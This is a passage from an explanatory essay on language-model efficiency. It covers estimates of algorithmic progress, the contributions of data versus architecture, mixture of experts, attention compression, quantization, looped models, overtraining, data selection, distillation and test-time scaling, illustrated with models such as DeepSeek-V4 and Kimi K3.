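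The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter gives totals from 485× to 35,860×, though the two large changes account for most of the gain in every version. Their share may be underestimated, because Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts designs as a fixed gain of 2×. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that found a gain of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20× at 10^20. The two estimates are inconsistent, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

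### What a small laboratory gets from copying

A small laboratory that copies a method may gain much less from it than a frontier developer does, because the gain depends on the scale of training. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 improved efficiency by perhaps 20× for training runs of 10^16 FLOP. By comparison, better chips would give about 32× over ten years if their performance doubled every two years.

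Copying can also leave the small laboratory further behind, even though both laboratories' models improve. Suppose a rival has 1,000 times as much compute. On the curves above, the rival's reducible loss (the part above 1.9) is 63% of the small laboratory's if both use LSTMs, and 53% if both switch to Transformers.

However, a run of 10^16 FLOP is tiny; even Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about 7 × 10^23. A developer training at Llama's scale already benefits greatly from Transformers, and it can also train its model on a stronger model's outputs, which these experiments did not test. Its disadvantage is greatest for methods that help only in the largest runs. These are also hard for a small laboratory to discover, because they show little benefit in small experiments.

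Scale also matters for forecasts of a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep accelerating AI research without any extra compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulated this, and it happened in 49% of runs. The share was 0% in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The simulation takes its rates from past progress and does not model limits on training compute. If much of that progress came from growing compute, researchers with a fixed supply would advance more slowly. Forethought adds that the past may be a poor guide in either direction, since larger training runs could make new kinds of improvement possible.

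### Better data or better models?

Gundlach and colleagues held the training text fixed, so their experiments can't show how much improvements in data contributed. Beren Millidge had argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from data, but based this on experience rather than detailed measurements.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the two separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection whose makers trained a filter to select useful text. Losses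 on different texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

With 10^19 FLOP of training compute, improvements in data from 2019 to 2025 were worth 12.0× as much compute, and improvements in models were worth 3.7×. The two effects were mostly independent, so better data helped old and new models alike. Multiplied together, they give a gain of about 44× over six years, or 1.9× a year. Data accounts for about two thirds of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

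Patel and Han give several reasons why this may not hold for large models. Poor text takes up capacity that a small model needs for better text, but a large model can absorb much more, including low-quality text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to repeat it many times, which can do more harm than adding worse text. Many improvements to model design were also meant to make large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable or reducing the memory it needs, rather than to save compute at a small scale.

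The amount of text matters too. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, which even the 2019 collection could supply. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 1.8 trillion tokens and would have to repeat that collection about 200 times. For large models, the main benefit of newer collections may be their size, which this experiment barely tests.

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), doubts that data explains most of the gains. The post examines a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible. With data and model size held fixed, progress since GPT-2 comes to about 1.6× a year, or about 2.2× when data improvements are included. But Gundlach suspects that much of the data gain comes from using text better, for instance by repeating it less often than GPT-2's developers did, and estimates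 the gain from quality alone at 2× to 4×. Training on filtered educational text may also raise benchmark scores simply because the text resembles the benchmarks. This objection applies to Patel and Han too, since they measured benchmark scores.

Training costs have fallen for the same mix of reasons. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and a program called nanochat can now train a model for $73 that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this 600-fold drop could break down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from software tuned to the hardware and 8× from better data. In these rough guesses, data is again the largest factor.

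| Estimate | Period | What is held fixed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*: 3× a year | 2012–2023 | Pretraining performance | Assumes all laboratories have equally good methods |
| Ho and colleagues: 6× a year; direct comparisons 2× to 400× | Mainly 2023–2025 | Capability on a combined scale | The effect of compute comes from 12 Llama models |
| MIRI: 16× to 60× a year | 2023–2025 | Score on a ten-benchmark index | Few models per score level; ignores inference compute |
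| *The Price of Progress*: price falls 5× to 10× a year | Up to 2025 | Benchmark score | Includes hardware and competition |
| Gundlach and colleagues: 2.1× a year | 2012–2023 | Loss and training text | Extrapolates from models with at most 29 million parameters |
| Gundlach: 1.6× a year | 2019–2026 | Loss, data and model size | Some methods may work only for small models |
| Patel and Han: 12.0× from data and 3.7× from models over six years | 2019–2025 | Average score on ten easy benchmarks | Tests only runs of up to 10^19 FLOP |

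## How can a model's design reduce the compute each answer takes?

Changes in model design account for part of the yearly gains in efficiency, and many recent changes reduce the compute needed to run a model as well as to train it. Each layer of a Transformer has two main parts. Attention relates a token to the earlier ones, and a feed-forward network then processes each token on its own. The feed-forward networks hold most of the parameters, but attention uses more compute when texts are very long, so developers use different methods to reduce the compute each part needs.

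### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has many small feed-forward networks in each layer instead of one large one, and uses only a few of these "experts" for each token. Mixtral 8x7B, an early open-weight example, has eight experts per layer and uses two. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) reports that it has 47 billion parameters, about 13 billion of them active for each token. These figures imply that one expert from every layer adds up to about 5.7 billion parameters, and everything outside the experts to about 1.7 billion, since 1.7 + 8 × 5.7 ≈ 47 and 1.7 + 2 × 5.7 ≈ 13. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, Mixtral therefore needs the compute of a 13-billion-parameter model but the memory of a 47-billion-parameter one.

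A small component called the router picks the experts. In DeepSeek-V3, whose design the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out in full, most layers have 256 experts to choose from and one shared expert that processes every token. The router first gives each of the 256 a score:

s_i = sigmoid(u · e_i)

Here u is the list of numbers that represents the token, and e_i is a list of the same length that expert i acquires in training. The sigmoid function turns their product into a number between 0 and 1. The router keeps the eight experts with the highest scores and divides each score by the sum of the eight, which gives weights g_i that add up to 1. The layer's output is then:

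output = u + shared(u) + Σ g_i × expert_i(u)

Without correction, a router tends to favour a few experts. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that the others then get too little training. Uneven use also wastes hardware, because experts sit on different chips and the other chips must wait for the busiest one. The older remedy adds a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek-V3 mostly avoids this by adding a bias to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts by a small fixed amount and raises the bias of underused ones. The bias affects which experts the router picks but not the weights g_i.

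DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using every parameter for every token would have taken 6 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek reported that the final training took 2.8 million chip-hours and put its cost at $5.6 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour and not counting earlier research and experiments.

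The 18-fold difference overstates the benefit, because a model that used all 671 billion parameters would probably have been better. A fairer measure is how much compute an ordinary ("dense") model needs to do equally well. *Tying the Loop* (Jaggi, 2026) cites a result that OLMoE, a model with 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters active, can outperform dense models trained with six to seven times as much compute.

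Open-weight developers have since built much larger MoE models. Kimi is the model series of the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
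| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| K2-Horizon (largest version) | 2026 | 375 billion | 23 billion | 6.1% |

A model that activates only a small share of its parameters can still need a lot of compute for each answer. Kimi K3 uses just 16 of its 896 experts, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), but it has more than three times the active parameters of *Kimi K2* (2025), so it needs more than three times the compute per token, excluding attention. Moonshot used the efficient design to build a stronger model rather than to reduce the compute per token.

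DeepSeek did both. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Pro version trained on 33 trillion tokens, which works out at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times as much as DeepSeek-V3. The Flash version took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and before post-training it beat the older DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 37 billion active parameters, on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, Flash scored 68.3 and V3.2 scored 65.5. Flash also had better data and training methods, so the improvement is not due to its design alone. The effect of its small size is clearest in factual recall. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, Flash scored 30.1 and Pro scored 55.2, in line with Li's finding that total size limits how many facts a model can store.

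MoE models are awkward to run. DeepSeek's smallest deployment of V3 for generating text used 320 chips, with one expert on each of 256 chips and the shared expert and copies of heavily used experts on the other 64. Each token's data has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts and back. Only a company with many users can keep all those chips busy.

MoE models can also cause problems in training. DeepSeek-V4's loss sometimes jumped, and DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the MoE layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. One fix was to pick experts using a slightly older copy of the model's parameters. This slowed training by about 20% while it was on, so DeepSeek switched it on only after a jump. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why the fix works. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) also reports that MoE models overfit more than dense ones when developers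 repeat training text, which could become a serious drawback if good text runs short.

### Attention and the memory of long texts

For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of all earlier tokens, and the closer the match, the more of that token's value goes into the result. A layer has many "heads" that do this in parallel with different queries, keys and values. Since the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, the model stores them instead of computing them again. This store is the KV cache, and its size is:

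memory = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The factor of 2 accounts for storing both keys and values. A model with 80 layers, 64 heads and 128 two-byte numbers per head needs 2.6 megabytes of cache per token. A text of 100,000 tokens then takes 262 gigabytes, nearly twice as much as the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. All users can share one copy of the parameters, but each conversation needs its own cache. Compute also grows, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the total work of attention.

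The simplest way to shrink the cache is grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. With 8 sets instead of 64, the cache in the example shrinks from 262 to 33 gigabytes. Sharing reduces how much distinct information the heads can store, but the method is still common, and *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) uses it.

DeepSeek-V3 compresses the cache instead. For each token, a layer stores a small extra key that records the token's position and one short list of numbers from which it can compute the keys and values of every head. If the key and list together came to 576 numbers per layer, the cache in the example would be about 9 gigabytes. Expanding the list takes some extra arithmetic. DeepSeek reported performance comparable to ordinary attention.

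Grouping and compression make each entry smaller, but the model still has to compare every query with every earlier token. Sparse attention avoids most of those comparisons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro alternates between two versions of it, both of which also merge tokens:

- Compressed sparse attention merges every 4 tokens into one entry. A quick scoring step, done in 4-bit numbers, ranks the entries, and the layer then runs full attention on only the best 1,024.
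- Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all of them.

Both compression methods also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since nearby text usually matters most. In a million-token text, the lighter compression leaves 250,000 entries, of which the model uses 1,024 at a time. The heavier compression leaves about 7,800. The quick scoring still covers all 250,000 entries, so the work keeps growing with the text's length, but much more slowly.

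With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 27% of the compute per token and 10% of the cache of DeepSeek-V3.2, by DeepSeek's own estimates, even though it has more active parameters. Its cache is about 2% of the size it would be with common grouped-query attention at 16 bits, or roughly 5 gigabytes instead of 250 for a 61-layer model like V4-Pro. Short conversations gain much less because attention accounts for little of their compute.

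The scoring step may skip an entry the model needs. On a million-token test of finding details in a long conversation, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 83.5, below Claude Opus 4.6 at 92.9 but above Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.3. The models differ in too many ways for these scores to show whether compression reduced DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy, or by how much. A fair test would compare two versions of one model that differ only in their attention mechanism.

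Other developers replace most attention layers with layers that take less compute. A sliding-window layer attends only to the most recent tokens, perhaps 4,096 of them, so its cache stops growing once the text is longer than that. Laguna S 2.1, which Raschka describes in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, has 36 sliding-window layers and 12 layers with ordinary attention over the whole text.

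Kimi K3 uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers. Each head in these layers keeps a single table of 128 × 128 numbers and updates it with every token, instead of keeping a cache that grows, as codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The table holds as many numbers as the ordinary keys and values of 64 tokens, so it saves memory on any longer text. But new information overwrites old, and a table of fixed size can't hold every detail of a long book, so K3's other 24 layers can look up any earlier token. These are about one in four layers, the most common proportion in 2026 according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*. Only they need a growing cache, so it is about a quarter of the size it would be if every layer had one. K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, made those 24 layers sparse, as Raschka notes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

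Mixed designs need new software. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes managing two kinds of memory at once, a cache that grows and a table that gets overwritten. Most assumptions built into existing software for running models did not always hold.

*Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports Moonshot's claim that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. That figure combines the effects of the new attention mechanism, a sparser MoE design, better training methods and better data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the model's design contributed.

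### Storing numbers in fewer bits

Storing parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks a 70-billion-parameter model from 140 to 35 gigabytes and makes answers faster. To generate one token for one user, a chip has to read every active parameter from memory. At 3.5 terabytes a second, reading 140 gigabytes takes 40 milliseconds and reading 35 takes 10, so the upper limit rises from 25 to 100 tokens a second.

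Quantization converts numbers to fewer bits by rounding them. One common 4-bit format has only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. To store the parameters 0.02, −0.31, 0.44 and 1.2, the software can divide them all by a scale of 0.2, so that the largest becomes 6, and round the results to 0, −1.5, 2 and 6. Multiplying by the scale again gives 0, −0.3, 0.4 and 1.2. The 0.02 has become 0, and the other parameters are at or near their original values.

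Outliers make this much worse. If the last parameter had been 12 instead of 1.2, the scale would have been 2 and the other three parameters would have become 0. Developers therefore give each small block of numbers its own scale, so that an outlier affects only the parameters in its own block. DeepSeek-V4 uses blocks of 32 for its 4-bit parameters. If every block of 32 has an 8-bit scale, each parameter takes 4.25 bits on average, and the 70-billion-parameter model takes 37 gigabytes.

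#### Training in 8 bits

Training is harder at low precision because each update changes a parameter only slightly, and rounding can erase the change. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with most multiplications in 8 bits, which in theory doubles their speed compared with 16 bits. It kept the main copy of the parameters at higher precision, along with sensitive parts such as attention and the routers. Nvidia's H800 chips kept only about 14 bits when adding up the 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the running totals into 32-bit storage after every 128 terms.

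DeepSeek tested the method on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, and the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss in 16-bit training. DeepSeek considers that difference normal variation between runs. If it were a real and lasting increase, it would matter, because large models are already close to the lowest possible loss. By the corrected formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, lowering a loss of 1.92 by 0.25% takes nearly 30% more compute. Doubling the speed of most multiplications would probably still be worth the higher loss.

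#### 4-bit models and long reasoning

DeepSeek-V4 lowers precision to 4 bits, but only in post-training and mainly for the experts, which take up most of the memory. At each training step, the software rounds the expert parameters to 4 bits, runs the model with the rounded values and applies the update to a 32-bit copy. The model learns parameters that still work after rounding. This approach is called quantization-aware training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes using it with 4-bit parameters and 8-bit activations (the intermediate results a model computes for each token).

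Storing parameters in 4 bits instead of 8 takes less memory and reduces the data that has to be moved. On current chips, multiplying 4-bit parameters by 8-bit activations is no faster than using 8 bits for both, though DeepSeek expects that future chips could do this arithmetic a third more efficiently.

Anyone with the parameters can also quantize a finished model without further training, which takes less compute but is riskier. The group QuantTrio converted Kimi K3 to several formats and, in *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, reported errors in the stored numbers of 0.04 at 4 bits, 0.18 at 3 bits and 0.45 at 2 bits. At 2 bits, 12% of the values fell outside the range that the format can represent, compared with 0.6% at 4 bits. These figures don't measure accuracy, and a larger rounding error need not lead to proportionally more wrong answers, but they suggest that removing each bit below 4 harms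 the model much more than going from 8 bits to 4.

Rounding could harm long reasoning more than short answers, because one bad token can spoil what follows. Suppose rounding adds a 1 in 100,000 chance per token of a mistake the model never corrects. It would then add such a mistake to about 1% of 1,000-token answers and about 18% of 20,000-token chains of thought. Real models correct some of their mistakes, so these figures may be too high.

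The best counterevidence is DeepSeek-V4-Pro itself. With 4-bit experts and up to 384,000 tokens of context, it solved 95.2% of the problems from a February 2026 mathematics competition, close to GPT-5.4 at 97.7%. Long reasoning can therefore work at 4 bits if the developer trains for it. The result doesn't show what V4-Pro would have scored at 16 bits, and it is weak evidence about models that someone else quantized after training. A good mathematics score also doesn't rule out changes in how safely a compressed model behaves.

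### Using the same parameters more than once

Unlike MoE models, which have many parameters and use each one rarely, looped models such as Inkling 2 Mini have fewer parameters and use each one repeatedly. *DeepLoop* (2026) defines a looped model as one that stores K layers and runs them for R rounds, which takes the arithmetic of K × R layers. Looping therefore saves parameter memory but doesn't reduce the number of operations compared with an ordinary model of K × R layers. Each round normally produces its own keys and values, so the KV cache doesn't shrink either.

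Nanbeige 4.2 3B runs its 22 layers twice. According to Raschka, its developers found that running them twice was the best compromise, with about 75% of the token efficiency of a standard design. Running them more times barely helped and made training much slower.

Looped models do better when models are compared by parameter count. Jaggi describes the looped Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and matched standard models with 4 and 8 billion. Looping did not help them store more facts, since looped and ordinary models both held about 2 bits per parameter, but it did help them combine facts in several steps. This fits the idea that reasoning needs more computation and knowledge needs more parameters. The extra computation happens inside the model and does not appear in the written chain of thought.

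Training a looped model also takes care, because one update to a shared layer takes effect in every round. If the rounds all push a parameter in the same direction, the update can be too large by a factor of R, the number of rounds. DeepLoop makes the updates smaller to compensate.

Identical rounds limit what the model can do, so some designs add a small correction for each one. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) gives the cost. For a table of parameters with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, L rounds and corrections of size r, the number of parameters is:

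d_in × d_out + L × r × (d_in + d_out)

With 4,096 inputs and outputs, four rounds and r = 16, the shared table has 16.8 million parameters and the corrections add 0.5 million in total. Four separate tables would need 67 million.

Jaggi's method shares only the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. Each group of four neighbouring layers uses the same experts, but every layer keeps its own attention and router. The first two and last two layers share nothing. This cut a model from 7.12 to 3.50 billion parameters with the same compute per token. Loss rose from 2.820 to 2.825, and average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 47.4% to 47.5%. Training ran 23.7% faster because the chips had fewer parameters to load and update.

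In smaller models, the same sharing raised the loss by 0.05 to 0.07. Jaggi then used the saved parameters for additional experts in the shared layers, which returned the models to their original size and brought the loss to about 0.03 below the originals'. Sharing attention as well as experts would have roughly doubled the increase in loss in the small test models and saved few additional parameters, since most are in the experts.

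It is too early to conclude that half of an MoE model's parameters are unnecessary. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 15.7 billion tokens, or about 12 tokens per active parameter, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on more than 600 per active parameter. A model trained on so little text may not yet use the full capacity of its parameters. The six benchmarks also test mostly common sense and school science, not the rare facts that a model with half the parameters would be most likely to lose.

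### How the methods combine in DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses most of these methods together, though it doesn't loop. It also has a small module that predicts the token after the next one. When the model writes an answer, it can use this prediction as a draft. If the main model confirms the draft, one pass yields two tokens.

| Method | Training | Memory | Speed of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
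| Mixture of experts | About 33 times less compute than using all parameters | No saving, as every expert must be loaded | Less arithmetic and fewer parameters to read per token |
| Compressed and sparse attention | Cheaper for long texts | KV cache about 2% of a common 16-bit design | 27% of V3.2's compute per token at a million tokens |
| 4-bit experts | Faster generation of attempts in RL | About a quarter of the 16-bit size | Less data to read, but no faster arithmetic yet |
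| Predicting an extra token | Slightly more work per token | Slightly more | Up to two tokens per pass |

Even at 4 bits per parameter, the model would take up about 800 gigabytes of memory, plus 5 gigabytes for each million-token conversation. A data centre can share the 800 gigabytes among thousands of users, but someone who wants to run a model at home would be better off with a small one that reasons well.

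## How do developers train a small model to reason well?

Developers give small models much more training than their size would normally justify. They also choose the training text carefully, use stronger models as teachers and let the small model reason at length before it answers.

### Overtraining

Overtraining uses extra compute during training but saves some on every answer afterwards, so it pays off if people use the model enough. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, makes a convenient example. The constants of Besiroglu and colleagues give it a predicted loss of:

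1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2,085.43/D^0.3658 = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

Halving the parameters raises the size penalty from 0.0815 to 0.1037. To keep the loss the same, the data penalty must fall to 0.0530, which takes about 3.65 trillion training tokens and raises training compute by 30%. The smaller model uses 70 billion fewer operations per token, so it recovers the extra training compute after processing about 2.5 trillion tokens. That is 2.5 billion answers of a thousand tokens, or fewer than four for each weekly user of leading AI systems.

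| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens served before it saves compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | – |
| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 7.7 × 10^23 | 2.5 trillion |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 3.1 × 10^24 | 24 trillion |

Halving the model again, to 17.5 billion parameters, is much less worthwhile because it takes over five times Chinchilla's training compute. The smaller model uses less total compute for training and serving than the 35-billion-parameter one only after serving about 66 trillion tokens. Below about 10.7 billion parameters, no amount of training text would be enough to match Chinchilla, because the size penalty alone would exceed Chinchilla's two penalties combined.

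These results are sensitive to the constants. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, the 35-billion-parameter model would need 8% less training compute than Chinchilla, and overtraining would appear to require no extra compute.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, tested whether small models keep improving for that long. They trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The loss of the smallest was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter. They trained the larger ones on at most 1,000 tokens per parameter, and these showed no plateau either. But the extra text helped less than a formula fitted to ordinary training runs would predict, so the last row of the table, at almost 1,700 tokens per parameter, is probably too optimistic.

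Overtraining can also make a model harder to improve later. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model from different points in its pretraining and trained each to follow instructions. The copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better beforehand than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but about 2% worse on several standard tests afterwards. In separate experiments with tiny models, adding the same amount of random noise to the parameters harmed a model more the longer it had been trained. Quantization also disturbs the parameters, so it may harm heavily overtrained models more.

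The 7-billion-parameter OLMo showed no such decline at 3 trillion tokens, which is only about 430 tokens per parameter. This doesn't show where the limit lies for larger models, but a developer can't assume a better base model will still be better after post-training.

### Choosing the text

As Patel and Han argue, a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text. *MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta chose the data for its 950-million-parameter reasoning model.

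The developers first built small "probe" collections of good text about code, mathematics and general knowledge. A classifier picked out educational text, a language model judged how useful each sample was for reasoning, and software removed near-duplicates. The developers then measured progress by a model's loss on these probes, which let them compare datasets without using the benchmarks.

Next they trained models with one dataset left out at a time:

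benefit of a dataset = probe loss without it − probe loss with it

Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a broad collection of educational web pages, hurt performance the most in all three areas, including code and mathematics. Training on code also helped mathematics more than training on mathematical web pages helped code. A developer who wants a model that reasons well therefore needs to train it on more than mathematics.

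Zhao and colleagues estimated the influence of individual training examples to decide how much of each dataset to use. An influence score compares the parameter change that an example would cause with the change that would lower the probe loss, and the example helps if the two point in the same direction. They set each dataset's share of the training text in proportion to its average influence per token. This mixture gave better predictions on code, mathematics and knowledge benchmarks than equal shares did.

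Late in pretraining, the developers rescored the examples with the partly trained model and dropped every one that no longer helped. After two rounds of 100 billion tokens, most examples scored zero or below, so they stopped.

The whole process used 4.2 trillion tokens, drawn from about 2 trillion different ones. Alibaba trained Qwen3-0.6B on 36 trillion, or 60,000 per parameter. *Sub-Billion Reasoning Didn't Start with RL* compares the finished models:

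| Test | MobileLLM-R1-950M | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.5 | 11.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 19.9 | 14.9 |

Meta's model did about as well after much less training, using less than an eighth of the text. But it is also more than 50% larger, so the comparison shows no gain in reasoning per parameter.

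Data selection also explains less of the model's lead over other open models than the headline scores suggest. Zhao and colleagues report that the model scored five times as high as a larger OLMo-2 model on the MATH benchmark. When they gave both models the same final training on worked solutions, theirs scored 57.8 and OLMo-2 scored 53.0, so most of the original gap must have come from that stage. Selection mattered more for the 360-million-parameter version, which scored 19.2 after the same training, compared with 5.2 for another model of the same size.

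The worked solutions are synthetic data, which is text that a model wrote. Synthetic data suits mathematics and programming because a developer can generate many solutions to one problem and keep only those that pass a check. Using a stronger model to write the solutions is a form of distillation.

### Learning from a stronger model

#### Matching probabilities

In its original form, distillation trains a small "student" to predict the same probabilities as a larger "teacher". Ordinary pretraining gives the student only the token that actually came next. A teacher might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 8% as the next token in a sentence about Australia's capital, and almost nothing to "banana". The student's loss for that token is:

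loss = −Σ p(v) × ln q(v)

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers every possible token. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. The student therefore gets more information from each token than it would from the text alone, including which mistakes are plausible.

Distillation also requires compute for the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* finds that distillation beats ordinary pretraining if the teacher already exists or will train many students, but only up to a compute level that rises with the student's size. If a developer would have to train a teacher for just one student, training the student directly works better.

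#### Training on written reasoning

A developer can also have the teacher solve problems, then train the student on the text the teacher writes. This requires only the teacher's output, so the teacher can even be a rival's closed model.

DeepSeek popularised the method for reasoning in January 2025. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek trained its large R1 model with RL, then used about 800,000 samples, selected with R1's help, to train existing open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter students solved 55.5% and 69.7% of the AIME 2024 problems. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter student also beat a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained with RL alone.

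*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) suggests that RL mainly made one 7-billion-parameter model more likely to find solutions it could already reach. The paper gave the original, distilled and RL-trained versions of the model up to hundreds of attempts at each problem and counted the problems that each version solved at least once. The distilled version solved more than the original at every number of attempts. These results cover one small model and the RL methods of the time, so they don't show that larger RL runs have the same limit.

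Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains that a student trained to copy a teacher's text sees only situations that the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it hasn't been trained to recover, and the errors can build up over a long answer. The student may also pick up the teacher's confident style without its accuracy.

#### On-policy distillation

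On-policy distillation deals with this by letting the student write the answer and having the teacher score every token of it:

penalty = ln q(token) − ln p(token)

The penalty for each token is ln(q/p), where q is the student's probability and p is the teacher's. If the student gave a token a 50% chance and the teacher gave it 5%, the penalty is ln 10, or about 2.3. The average penalty over the student's own text is called the reverse KL divergence, and training lowers it.

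The post gives the example of a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. A 4-billion-parameter student treated it as plain arithmetic and missed that the ice melts. The penalties, based on the teacher's probabilities, were high for the phrases that led into the arithmetic and almost zero for the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from those phrases. RL would have given the whole attempt a single bad score.

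On-policy distillation can take much less compute than RL. In Alibaba's results for Qwen3, RL raised a distilled model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% using 17,920 chip-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it from 55.0% to 74.4% using 1,800. Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation to raise a similar 8-billion-parameter model from 60% to 70%, and estimated that this took 9 to 30 times less compute than training on more of the teacher's text. That estimate is an extrapolation, because nobody ran the longer training. The teacher was a finished Qwen3 model of the same size, so the experiment shows a way to transfer an ability that a model of that size already had, using little compute. None of these figures includes the compute used to create the teacher.

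By 2026, developers were using distillation for large models too. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron 3 Ultra all learned from several specialist teachers, each trained with RL in a single area such as mathematics or code. The teachers were usually the same size as the student. Distilling them into one student avoids a common problem in which a model loses one skill while RL teaches it another.

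#### Does distillation make a model denser?

Good results from distillation don't guarantee high capability density. Xiao and colleagues checked models made by distillation or by pruning (deleting the parameters that seem to matter least), and found that only Gemma-2-9B was denser than the original. They suspect the others had too little training afterwards.

This 2024 finding covers base models, before post-training, so it does not contradict DeepSeek's results with written reasoning. But it does mean that a developer who halves a model's size should expect it to lose some ability unless the smaller model gets a lot more training. A student model may also take on traits of its teacher that nobody meant to pass on, which matters for safety.

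### Reasoning for longer instead of adding parameters

Small models can also make up for their size with inference compute. The simplest way is to try a problem several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A 7-billion-parameter model can make ten attempts with the compute a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one, provided the answers are equally long. If the small model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, ten attempts give it an 89% chance of at least one right answer. The large model would need to be right 89% of the time to match that.

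But an average of 20% could also mean that the small model always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest, in which case more attempts wouldn't help. Real models fall between these extremes, so a fair comparison has to measure how success varies from problem to problem.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, built that variation into a formula and fitted it to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. In a simpler version, they added a term for the number of attempts to the usual loss formula:

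L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

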